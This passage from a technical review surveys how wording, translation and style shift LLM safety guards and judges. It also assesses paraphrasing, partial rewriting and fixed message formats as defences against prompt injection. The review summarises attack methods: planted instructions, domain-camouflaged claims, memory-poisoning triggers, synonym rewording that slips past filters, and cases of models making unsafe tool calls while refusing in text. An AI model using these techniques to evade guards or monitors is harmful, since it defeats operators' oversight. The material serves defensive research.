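| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Safiron (purpose-built) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| TS-Guard (purpose-built) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentDoG (purpose-built) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent (purpose-built) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.7 |

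Under English rewording, no general-purpose model exceeded its control by more than 1.4 points, and the average excess was about 0.6. The average excess was 2.0 points for the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to judge agents. Specialised training may have tied these models more closely to the form of their training examples, but four models are too few to establish that.

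Even when rewording rarely flips a guard's decisions, the flips can lean consistently in one direction. With the polite, wordy version, the share of safe steps blocked fell 4.8 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and rose 3.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B, so a builder can't assume that politeness makes all guards more lenient.

Every guard that was sensitive to wording changed more verdicts when requests were translated than when they were reworded in English. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps, while only models with fewer than 10 billion detected significantly fewer attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate for unsafe steps fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic. The changes were concentrated in a few requests. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts on the Turkish versions overall, but for one request about a hotel in Paris,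 the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow, because they group the steps by agent run even though the study has only 58 requests.

These results don't show that guards are stable when someone rewords untrusted text, because the emails, web pages and tool outputs where prompt injections appear were identical in every version. The first agent's summary in the incident example would also be part of the fixed text. Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable because its verdicts on these steps didn't depend on the user's request, which was the text the researchers reworded. One of the 19 guards was the same model with that request removed, and the two agreed on all 3,660 verdicts for the original wording.

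The researchers also rejected any rewording that added urgency or permission. That is sensible in a test of equivalence, but it leaves out a tone that could plausibly influence an agent. They didn't search for the most extreme wordings either.

### Rewriting the proposed action

*ToolRosetta*, a companion study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), kept the request fixed and rewrote the action that the guard had to judge. An agent can book the same hotel through a structured record, a line of Python or a shell command. A program produced each version and parsed it back to confirm that the action had not changed.

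The leading general-purpose models were again nearly stable, but four of five purpose-built guards blocked safe actions 21 to 47 percentage points more often when the actions were written in shell form. TS-Guard's false alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. The fifth guard, StepGuard, did not change, perhaps because its developers had trained it on different actions in the same context. A forty-line parser that restores the original record removes the shift completely, but only because these actions can be parsed exactly, unlike a free-text summary.

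The guards' verdicts also depended on the agent's explanation of its next action. Removing that explanation changed up to 12.5% more verdicts than the control did. This is a weakness if the agent has already been steered, because its explanation may repeat the influence. An agent that restarts the database after an urgent message would probably describe the restart as urgent, and the guard would then treat that description as a reason to approve it.

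### Training guards to ignore paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos reworded a third kind of text, a model's reply to a user. Six open guards scored how safe each reply was, with 1 meaning safe. For each group of replies, the table gives the lowest and highest results among the six guards.

| Guard's score for the original reply | Replies whose verdict changed for at least one paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.80% |
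| Between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24% to 83% |
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

The high rates for confidently unsafe replies (75.00%, 60.00% and 35.71%) probably come from very few examples. They would fit groups of just 4, 5 and 14 replies.

To make the scores more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos gave all the paraphrases of a reply one target score and trained the guard to reduce its average distance from it:

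$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

where *p*ᵢ is the score of paraphrase *i* and *p̂* is the target. With the mean score as the target, the guards changed their verdicts least often, partly because training pushed the scores towards "safe". Accuracy on a separate set of replies with human labels fell slightly, and the median target had the same fault.

They therefore chose the target according to the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. This trains the guard to match most of the set rather than the outliers. With this target, accuracy rose in five of the six guards and was almost unchanged in the sixth. In the larger Llama Guard 3, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

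The average flip rate fell from 28–51% before training to 7–25% after. This average weights the three groups in the table equally, so it doesn't show how often the verdict on a typical reply changes. Training also moves replies from one group to another, and that alone can change the rates.

Another of their results shows how large that effect can be. *Temperature scaling* divides every score's log-odds by a constant to make a model's confidence more accurate. It can't move a score across 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet for ShieldGemma, one of the guards, it cut the flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%, which can only be because it changed which replies counted as ambiguous.

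Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flip rates fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of guard and group, but among confidently safe replies they rose for three of the six guards. The training therefore carried over only in part.

Training a guard to give paraphrases consistent scores is harmful if the texts are not equivalent, and the filter that chose the paraphrases was imperfect. In one printed example, the original says to let nobody in, while the "paraphrase" says to prevent unauthorised access, which still lets authorised people enter. The guard scored the original 0.21 and the paraphrase 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards, so the earlier scores may have been more accurate.

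A second example is harder to judge. A formal sentence states that some people must return to their national jurisdictions, and a blunt one says that they should go back to their own country. The untrained guard scored the formal sentence 0.50 and the blunt one 0.02, and the trained guard scored them 0.19 and 0.06. The literal claims are similar, but the blunt version is a familiar insult, and contempt is one of the things this guard is meant to detect.

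### Style and the models that judge safety or quality

Researchers can avoid faulty paraphrases by leaving a text unchanged and adding other text around it. Zhou, Ye and colleagues did this in *Style Over Substance* (2026) with 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, using nine fixed additions and eight safety judges. Some additions only commented on the reply in a particular tone, while others also made a new claim.

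Additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, against noise of 0.5% or less. For the other language models, the rate was 0.6% or below. The most effective addition that made a claim led GPT-4o-mini to relabel 19.9% of harmful replies as safe, but changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Another addition of this kind flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. No addition made OpenAI's guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b change its verdicts more often than it did on identical input.

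As with tool descriptions, claims had larger effects than tone. But the reply still contained the full harmful text, so the claim was no reason to call it safe. The errors were also systematic, since taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini reduced the 19.9% only to 18.2%. Stricter grading instructions reduced it to 1.7%, even though the original instructions already required the model to judge content rather than tone.

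The wording of a judge's own rules can also change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that moving the exceptions in a safety policy to the front, without changing them, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Simple filters are also sensitive to wording. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, found that paraphrasing cut a phrase filter's block rate by 15 and 25 points in two categories of attack, but had no effect on usage limits, which don't depend on wording.

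Models that judge quality also respond to style. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with versions of the same content that had formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The formatting may make a text slightly easier to read, but the judges overrated that advantage.

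There is little sign that this sensitivity has declined since GPT-4o. Across the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance and GPT-4o changed 8.7, while the median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7.

### Whether a guard should respond to wording

There are good reasons to want a guard that ignores wording. Two people who ask for the same thing should get the same verdict, whatever their dialect or manners. An operator can predict how such a guard will behave, and a sender can't get a forbidden request through by repeatedly rephrasing it. The safety judges above responded to style, and harmful text passed as a result.

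The agent responds to wording, so a guard that gives the same score to all messages judged equivalent can't separate those that steer the agent from those that don't. Wording can also be part of the harm, as it is in an insult.

Training a guard to react as the agent does would not solve this. If a reassuring message makes the agent less cautious, a guard with the same tendencies may well give that message a lower risk score. A useful score would rise with the size of the message's effect on the agent, regardless of direction. The operator would have to recalibrate this score whenever the agent's model changed. The score would also flag honest urgent messages, much as a traffic normalizer sometimes breaks functions that honest users need.

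Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide some evidence that detecting an attack is a different task from detecting its influence. They compared five methods for detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, and separated the attacks that changed the model's response from those that failed. The scores below are for Qwen3.6-35B. Each is the probability that a method ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance.

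| Method | What it measures | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Attention Tracker | How far attention shifts from the user's task to the injected text | 0.949 | 0.691 |

The pattern was the same on Gemma 4. An obvious injection is easy to detect, but it may also be easy for the model to reject. Gupta and Tembey recommend measuring as close as possible to the point where the response forms. They caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could explain part of the pattern.

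These attacks contained explicit instructions, so it is unclear whether the result applies to a change of tone. Attention would be a poor signal in the incident example, because the second agent has to read the summary anyway. The operator would need to know how much the summary's wording changed the decision, beyond what its facts justified.

Detecting forbidden content and detecting wording that moves the agent conflict mainly when one score has to do both. A guard that checks for forbidden content should ignore wording unless the wording is itself the offence. A separate monitor could estimate how strongly a message's wording moves the particular agent reading it. This monitor wouldn't need to block messages and could send close decisions to a person.

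### Testing the guard and the agent together

None of these studies gave a guard and an agent the same set of meaning-preserving rewordings and compared their reactions. The closest is probably *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), which ran injected instructions through three detectors and two live models. The attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so a low score did not indicate a weak attack. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of about 1% or less of being an attack, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

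*GuardrailAgent* (2026) provides contrary evidence. A program replaced words in 1,440 known attack prompts with synonyms so that the prompts would no longer resemble a stored list. Of these, 232 passed the similarity check, 48 also passed a guard model, and 20 (1.4% of the total) succeeded against the target model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. Rewording that gets past a filter can evidently weaken an attack. But the program chose synonyms only to evade the list, and the target, ChatGLM3-6B, is an old model.

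A test also has to check the model's tool calls, not only its text. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, put 52 harmful requests to three Qwen3 models in six Korean forms, such as polite, urgent and authoritative. No form produced an unsafe reply when the models had no tools, but with tools they broke safety rules in 0% to 5.1% of neutral cases and 5.8% to 15.4% of urgent ones. In one example, the model refused in its text while making the unsafe tool calls, so a monitor that read only the text would have recorded a refusal.

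Kim's urgent version also told the model to skip checks, which changed the content of the request. Without that instruction, urgent requests still led to more violations than matched neutral ones in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

A proper paired test would send the same rewordings, checked for equivalence, to the guard and the agent, with repeated runs of each. It would record the guard's log-odds as well as its verdicts, because the score may shift informatively without crossing the threshold. It would include both random rewordings and ones chosen for their effect on the agent.

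Suppose that, among 1,000 rewordings of messages the guard allows, 100 change the agent's decision and 20 make the guard block the message. If the guard and agent react independently, about 2 rewordings should do both. An overlap of 15 would show that the guard and agent react to some of the same wording, and the operator might then be able to use small rises in the guard's score as a warning. If the guard's score fell on rewordings that changed the agent's decision, training the guard to ignore wording would remove a real danger. Even if all 20 blocked rewordings were among the 100 that changed the agent's decision, the other 80 would still get through.

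## Whether paraphrasing a message removes its influence

In the *paraphrase defence*, a separate sanitizer model rewords every incoming message, and the reader receives only the new version. If the sender's influence depended on the original wording, this may weaken or remove it without any need to identify which messages steer.

### How the defence works

The sanitizer rewrites text that comes from outside, such as a web page, an email or another agent's summary, but not the operator's own instructions. It has a model restate the text in different words, with the aim of preserving its meaning, then replaces the original with the rewrite in the reader's prompt. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, estimates that this adds one or two seconds and $0.001 to $0.003 per document.

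Jain and colleagues proposed paraphrasing as a defence in 2023. A prominent attack at the time added a string of odd characters to a request, which an automated search had tuned piece by piece until the model complied. Such a string works only if its exact characters reach the reader, and a paraphrase usually destroys it because it has no meaning to restate. Many later attacks use ordinary sentences, which a rewriting model can easily restate.

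### Influence from exact text, style and meaning

The effect of a faithful paraphrase depends on what carries the influence.

| Source of the influence | Examples | Effect of a faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | A tuned string, typing errors, the choice between two synonyms | Should remove it |
| Style | An urgent or reassuring tone | May weaken it, keep it or strengthen it |
| Meaning | A false claim about stock, an instruction | Must keep it |

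The last row shows the most serious limit of this defence. The largest effects on what agents chose or bought came from added claims, and paraphrasing a false claim doesn't make it true. The objective paraphrase in *ToolTweak* probably worked by leaving out the boasts. A rewriter that drops claims from a message changes its content, and it may drop true claims too.

Whether tone is part of the meaning depends on what the reader needs it for. With the defence in place, the reader is in effect two models in a row. If *T*(*m*) is the rewrite of message *m*, which can vary from run to run, the log-odds of a restart in the incident example become

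$$\ell_{g \circ T}(m) = \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[P_g(\text{restart} \mid T(m))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[P_g(\text{wait} \mid T(m))]}$$

where the average is over the rewrites that *T* might produce. The steering range falls to zero if *T* produces the same rewrites, equally often, whichever message in the class it receives. If the rewrites keep traces of the original wording, some of the range can remain. The table gives invented probabilities of a restart for two kinds of rewriter.

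| Summary | No rewriting | Plain paraphrase | Rewrite in a neutral tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Urgent | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Reassuring | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Steering range (log-odds) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The neutral rewrite removes nearly all the range among these three summaries, along with any evidence the tone contained. If the first agent uses an urgent tone mainly when a restart is necessary, the second agent will now miss some of those cases.

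### Explicit instructions

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested paraphrasing as one of nine existing defences against prompt injection. In their widest test, the reader had to do one of seven language tasks on a text in which an attacker had planted an instruction to do another of the seven. This gave 42 pairs of tasks, with 100 examples each. The *attack success rate* in this test is the percentage of attempts in which the reader answered the planted task, even if it also did the legitimate one.

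| Planted task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, paraphrased | Legitimate task correct, no defence | Legitimate task correct, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment between sentences | 100.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 48.2 |
| Matching duplicate sentences | 97.2 | 7.0 | 42.5 | 61.0 |
| Grammar correction | 88.5 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 58.4 |
| Sentiment | 87.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 60.2 |
| Summarising | 85.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 52.2 |
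| Hate speech detection | 62.7 | 7.7 | 18.0 | 55.0 |
| Spam detection | 0.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 | 52.8 |

Paraphrasing greatly weakened every attack that had worked without it. Datta and colleagues attribute the odd result for spam to the scoring, because the spam task's labels rarely appear in replies to other tasks.

The attack's success rate differs between the legitimate tasks, which the averages don't show. The published mean and spread for entailment would be consistent with the attack never succeeding against five of the six legitimate tasks and succeeding 23% of the time against the sixth. For summarising, the spread is larger than the mean.

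Scoring may also exaggerate the improvement. For the five tasks with fixed labels, an attack counted as successful only if the reply contained one of the planted task's labels. If the rewriter replaced "entailment" with another word, the reader could follow the planted instruction and answer with the new word, and the attack would count as a failure. This can't explain the whole drop in successful attacks, because the reader also did the legitimate task correctly much more often.

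Paraphrasing a text often stops an attack that relies on a planted instruction, even though a faithful paraphrase should keep the instruction as part of the text's meaning. Datta and colleagues found one reason for this in a second test, where the material for 208 requests contained a planted command to print a fixed word. In 82.7% of cases, the rewriting model carried out the command instead of paraphrasing it, so the reader received the result of the command rather than the command itself.

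The defence therefore protected the reader partly because the attack succeeded on the rewriter instead. Datta and colleagues note that this may be acceptable if the rewriter is isolated and has no tools. But an attacker can still decide what the rewriter writes, and the reader has no other version of the message.

The protection in that test was also weaker. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, paraphrasing cut the success rates of four styles of attack from 66–87% to 31–42%. In a third test, which planted instructions in other kinds of material, paraphrasing cut the success rate by about half for emails, from 32.5% to 16.5%, and by somewhat more for question answering and summaries. For requests about code, the success rate fell only from 83.0% to 53.1%.

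The scores for legitimate tasks in the table are higher with paraphrasing because an undefended reader was doing the attacker's task instead, not because paraphrasing makes messages more useful. In the test with the 208 requests, paraphrasing lowered a judge's score for how well Llama 3 8B did the legitimate task from 95.9 to 90.1 out of 100 when there was no attack. Under the plainest attack, paraphrasing stopped about half of the successful attacks, but the score fell from 79.8 to 49.8 because it also spoiled many answers that would otherwise have been acceptable.

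### Planted text that reads like the rest of the document

An attacker can state the conclusion they want instead of giving a command. Pai's attacks do this in the professional vocabulary of the surrounding document. One planted passage, written like an analyst's comment, says that a fund's description of its own risk is too cautious and that the real risk is low. This is more like the false claims made to shopping agents than an order to change tasks.

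Pai first tested such passages in short, artificial documents, with 45 tasks and two versions of each passage. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) then used 122 real documents, including company filings, federal regulations, medical abstracts and software failure reports, all cut to at most 500 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the paraphrasing in both studies.

| Documents | Reader | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, paraphrased | Legitimate task completed, no defence | Legitimate task completed, paraphrased |
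|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 4.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Artificial | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| Artificial | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 3.3% | 72.2% | 78.3% |
| Real | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.4% | 24.6% | 91.8% | 82.8% |

In the real documents, paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 31 to 30 and completed tasks from 112 to 101. This is no evidence that paraphrasing helps against attacks, though with only 122 tasks, a reduction of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

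The kind of planted text probably explains much of the difference between this result and the fall from 100% to 3.8% that Datta and colleagues measured. A command to do an unrelated task stands out from the rest of the document, so a rewriter may drop it, obey it or describe it instead of repeating it. A faithful rewriter keeps a conclusion about the document's own subject because it looks like part of the content.

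That can't be the whole explanation, because Pai used the same kind of planted text in the artificial documents and paraphrasing helped there. The documents, tasks and planted passages were different. Chance may also have contributed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrasing lowered attack success by 10 points in one study and by 1 point in the other. The difference between those reductions has a standard error of about 7 points, even if every trial is treated as independent.

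The rewriter of the artificial documents may also have done more than paraphrase, since Pai describes the defence there as rewriting in neutral language. In the fund example, Gemini called the risk low after reading the original and medium-high after reading the rewrite. A faithful rewrite would still have reported the planted opinion. Either the rewriter dropped it or worded it so that Gemini gave it less weight.

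Pai attributes the failure on real documents to how tightly they mix facts with authoritative language. One company's filing gave a division's sales for two years and divided the increase between existing business and acquisitions. The paraphrase said only that revenue had grown substantially for both reasons. This is a good explanation of why the reader completed fewer tasks, but it doesn't directly explain why the planted conclusions survived. Perhaps a paraphrase that drops the figures but keeps the conclusion leaves the reader with less evidence to check it against.

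Successful attacks fell from 8 to 2 in the 24 financial documents and rose from 23 to 28 in the other 98. The effect may differ by field, but Pai warns against drawing conclusions from groups this small.

### Details that a faithful rewriter keeps

A good paraphrase must keep names, numbers and addresses exact because they are part of the meaning, so influence tied to those details can survive it. In the incident example, the name of the database has to reach the second agent unchanged.

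Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested paraphrasing as a defence against attacks that plant a false memory in an agent with long-term memory. The agent recalls the false memory when a later query contains a particular trigger. The researchers reworded memories before storage and queries before the search, and repeated the test with four rewriting models.

| Attack | Success after paraphrasing, across four rewriting models |
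|---|---|
| Trigger simply joined to the false memory | 0% to 4% |
| AgentPoison, an earlier attack | 0% |
| MINJA, an earlier attack | 27% to 30% |
| MemPoison, the new attack | 77% to 89% |

Without the defence, the new attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases. Wang and colleagues think it survives rewriting because its trigger reads like a name and is part of the sentence's meaning, whereas a rewriter can drop loosely attached words without changing the meaning. They designed the attack this way because many memory systems already summarise or reword what they store. The result therefore shows what an attacker who expects rewriting can do, but it is weak evidence of how often other text would survive.

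Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested rewording the user's query as a defence against planted text. Planted text can influence an agent only if a search finds it, so the attack adds a few words that bring the text's embedding close to that of an expected query. Rewording the query is meant to break this match. It lowered the share of planted texts that reached the top five results by less than 10% on most test collections. When the attacker prepared the text against several phrasings of the query, the attack recovered fully and sometimes did better than before.

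Rewording the query unsurprisingly made little difference, since search systems use embeddings largely because paraphrases tend to have similar ones. The planted text reached the agent unchanged, so the experiment is evidence about finding messages and doesn't show whether rewording a message weakens its effect on the reader.

### The rewording test in *Model Hypnosis*

Boix-Adsera and Tessler mention random paraphrasing as a possible defence against many small cues that push the same way. But they warn, based on a test that is easy to misread, that the relative effects of cues can persist when the surrounding text changes.

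The prompt in this test consisted of a sentence presenting a list of ten animals as the model's favourite things, followed by the question of whether it preferred 5 or 7. Boix-Adsera and Tessler had Claude write fifteen rewordings of the text around the list. They drew 1,000 random lists and gave each one to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in all sixteen versions. The list and the question stayed the same throughout. They summarise the result in a formula of this form:

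$$\ell_k(\text{list}) \approx c_k + \sum_{i \in \text{list}} s_i$$

where *k* is the version of the surrounding text, *c*ₖ is a constant for that version and *s*ᵢ is the effect of animal *i*. Rewording changed the constant a great deal. It barely changed the slope of the line relating the log-odds to the animals' combined score, which was 0.44 to 0.46 for Qwen and 0.44 to 0.48 for Llama. If the researchers re-estimated the animals' scores under each version, similar slopes would show only that the effects still added up, and individual animals might have changed places.

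On either reading, the animals were the cues and nobody reworded them. A faithful paraphrase would have kept them too, since replacing one animal with another changes the content. The test suggests that a list of animals keeps its influence when the text around it changes, but it does not show that rewording fails to remove the influence of cues that lie in the wording, such as those in the paraphrased story about a walk that moved Qwen3-8B from "no" to "yes". Rewriting that story would replace the word choices that carried the influence. Boix-Adsera and Tessler do not report running the steered versions of the story through a rewriter, which would test this directly.

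The additive law can be used to estimate how much influence a message would keep after paraphrasing. In the invented message of 20 sentences, the wording of each sentence raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.35, for a total increase of 7 from a starting value of −2.75. If a rewriter ignored the original wording completely, that increase would vanish on average. If 30% of the sentences kept their effect, an increase of 2.1 would remain, and the probability of "yes" would be about 34%. If 60% kept it, the probability would be about 81%. Rewriters probably do echo their source to some degree, for example by answering formal text with formal text, so someone would have to measure the share that survives to predict the effect of paraphrasing.

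Even a rewriter that kept none of the sender's wording would leave some variation, because the reader would respond to the new wording instead. This would still be an improvement, since the sender would not have chosen the new wording, and random wordings moved the models much less than aligned ones did.

### The rewriter's own voice

The remaining problem is that wording can steer a model even when no one chose it for that purpose, as the large changes in *c*ₖ show. Sixteen ways of introducing the same list pushed the same model towards different answers. A rewriting model also tends to favour certain words, so their effect on the reader may not average out over many messages.

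Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that these habits can reflect something the rewriter never states. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words related to the animal. A second judge later rejected only about 2% of those.

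They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a model with no stated preference. The table shows how much more often the first copy named the animal than the second did.

| Animal | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
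| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The preference passed on even when the sentences opposed it. The copy trained on a dolphin-loving model's paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the comparison copy did. Paraphrases of the same insults by a model with no stated preference had no clear effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. The researchers also looked for telltale words. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and once in the others, a tiny difference among 10,000 texts.

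This result comes from training a model on 10,000 examples ten times over, which changed its parameters, whereas a reader in a pipeline sees one rewrite and its parameters stay the same. The effect was also strong for only two of the five animals. The rewriter and the trained model were the same model, and the rewriter had instructions to fill its answers with its love for the animal. No one has shown that a single faithful paraphrase passes a preference to the model that reads it.

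The experiment suggests that passing a fidelity check doesn't prove a rewrite is neutral. Both sets of paraphrases passed the same strict check, yet they differed systematically enough for a model to learn a preference from one of them. Similarly, two rewriters could keep the meaning of an incident summary but still lean towards different decisions.

A constant bias in the rewriter is less dangerous to an operator than one the sender controls. If the rewriter raised the log-odds of a restart by 0.3 for every message, there would be too many restarts, but no sender would gain control, and the operator could measure the excess on past incidents and correct for it. A sender does gain control when a message changes how the rewriter writes, as happened in the 82.7% of cases in which a rewriter obeyed a planted command.

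### Rewriting only part of a message

Since rewriting everything loses facts, some researchers rewrite only the parts that look dangerous. In Pai's PARSE, a model first rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a document tells its reader what to do or conclude. Documents below 0.5 get an ordinary paraphrase. For the rest, a model scores how likely each sentence is to be planted and lists the document's facts. A second model then leaves sentences below 0.3 unchanged, lightly rewords those between 0.3 and 0.6, and neutralises the others. PARSE then checks that the result contains every listed fact and retries once if any are missing.

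On the 122 real documents, PARSE cut successful attacks from 31 to 19, and the reader completed 86.9% of its legitimate tasks. The one-sided p-value was 0.014, above the 0.007 threshold that Pai's seven comparisons require. A much simpler measure, marking the document as untrusted, allowed 23 successful attacks and kept task completion at 92.6%. PARSE also sent 72 of the documents to the ordinary paraphrase, which the same study had found no benefit from. Pai did not keep individual trial results, so it is impossible to tell whether the improvement came from the 50 documents that received the full treatment.

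The system separated planted sentences from genuine ones fairly well. In the 84 documents for which Pai could recover the scores, planted sentences averaged 0.41 and genuine ones 0.02. But only 42% of the planted sentences scored high enough to be neutralised. Pai also points out a weakness in the design: any false statement that gets onto the list of facts must appear in the rewrite. Pai did not test attackers who knew how PARSE worked.

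Datta and colleagues' own defence, SONAR, deletes text instead of rewriting it. It uses a small entailment model to find sentences that conflict with the user's request, and removes them along with closely connected neighbours. The entailment model produces only scores, so unlike a rewriter, it can't carry out a planted command. On the 208 requests, attack success with Llama 3 8B fell to 1% or less. SONAR reduced performance on clean material about as much as paraphrasing did, scoring 90.9 compared with 90.1, partly because it always deletes at least one sentence.

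Both systems lose the main advantage of paraphrasing, which is that it rewords the whole message. They target sentences that command, recommend or conflict with the task, and pass on most others word for word. A story about a walk in the woods contains nothing directive, so PARSE would probably leave its sentences alone or, if the whole message scored low, give it the ordinary paraphrase. SONAR might delete the story as irrelevant, but it would not reword any sentences it kept. In the incident example, a rewriter of this kind might remove a call for immediate action and leave the rest of an urgent summary unchanged.

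Another kind of targeted rewriting changes the form of a message. *Ask don't tell* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tries to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to, by turning the user's statements into questions before the model answers. "I'm sure this contract is valid" might become "Is this contract valid?", which no longer reveals what the user hopes to hear. Some users do this by hand. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response", though this report of a habit doesn't measure its effect.

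The rewriter still has to choose a form for the question, and that choice can influence the answer. Huang found that some models are biased toward particular answer words, so a model can answer "yes" or "no" to "Is this contract valid?" because of that bias rather than the contract. An open question such as "What determines whether this contract is valid?" avoids this problem but may not produce a decision.

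Turning statements into questions also deliberately removes information. Little is lost when a user asks about a contract, because the user's confidence is usually poor evidence about it. Between agents, though, the sender's confidence may be the main content of the message. If an engineer's agent writes that a restart is certainly necessary, and the rewriter changes this to "Is a restart necessary?", the second agent no longer knows that anyone has looked at the database.

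## Fixed message formats, averaging and training as alternatives to paraphrasing

A paraphrase is still free text, so it can carry over the sender's claims and some of the tone. A fixed format avoids this by sending no free text, and limits on tool arguments restrict what a misled agent can do. Averaging dilutes the effect of any one wording, and training is meant to make the reader less sensitive to wording.

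### One fixed string for each route

Pandey and colleagues tested a canonical form on their incident router. A program parses the sender's message, discards the text and forwards a fixed string for the parsed route. Each of the 16 routes has its own string, and the program sends REJECT if the message doesn't parse.

The receiver is a fixed parser, so the replacement makes no difference to it. Let *c*(*m*) be the string that replaces message *m*. Each string parses to the route it stands for, which means that

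$$c(c(m)) = c(m)$$

and a receiver that uses only the parsed route makes the same decision from the string as from the original. Mistakes carry over too. If the original names the wrong fault domain, so does the string. Pandey and colleagues compared the decisions before and after the replacement in 57,344 cases, and they always matched.

A short list of possible messages also limits how much a message can reveal, because a choice among *K* strings conveys at most log₂ *K* bits, or 4.09 bits for 17 strings. That is enough to pass on several private facts, but a sender who chose strings for that purpose would misroute most incidents. Pandey and colleagues use this trade-off to derive a tighter limit.

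Suppose that each record contains a private bit, such as whether a customer has complained, which is 0 or 1 equally often on every route. When a message goes to the correct route, its string depends only on the route and reveals nothing about the bit. Only routing errors can reveal anything. If a share ε of all messages goes to the wrong route, the error rate for records with one value of the bit can be at most 2ε, and it reaches that only if records with the other value never go wrong. The probability of any string, or set of strings, therefore differs by at most 2ε between the two values. The information about an evenly balanced bit can't exceed that difference, so

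$$I(B; C \mid R) \le 2\varepsilon$$

where *B* is the private bit, *C* the string and *R* the true route. With the 1.40% routing error that the researchers measured, the limit is 0.028 bits. Someone who tried to guess the bit from the string would be right between 48.6% and 51.4% of the time. The limit holds for any sender, however it picks its messages, because it could reveal more only by making more routing errors.

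The canonical form also reduces the steering range within each class to zero, since every wording in the class becomes the same string. This would also be true for a language model reader, but the guarantee that decisions stay the same would not apply, because the model might have decided differently, for good or bad reasons, after seeing the full text. The fixed string could also push the model towards one answer, but no sender could change that push, and the operator could measure it once for each route.

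The experiment used 64 synthetic records, a sender with 1.5 billion parameters and a receiver that ignored wording from the start. It is good evidence that the router works, but it doesn't show how a language model would perform with so little to read. The guarantee doesn't cover receivers that need free text, and a sender can still falsify the fields, for instance by reporting a minor fault as severe.

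### Free text inside a typed message

The second agent in the incident example needs to know what broke, so its builder might keep the typed fields and add a free-text summary. That summary would again allow every wording that the canonical form removed. In the invented message of 20 sentences with two wordings each, the choice of wording would still carry 20 bits and give a steering range of 14 if the message were put inside a typed record.

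The builder could instead add a field for each fact the agent needs. Suppose one field names one of 200 components and another names one of 50 symptoms. With the 16 routes and REJECT, there are 160,001 possible messages, or 17.3 bits. That is far more than 4.09 bits, but two reports of the same fault are identical, whatever the tone of the originals. A new kind of fault has no code, however, so a person has to deal with it.

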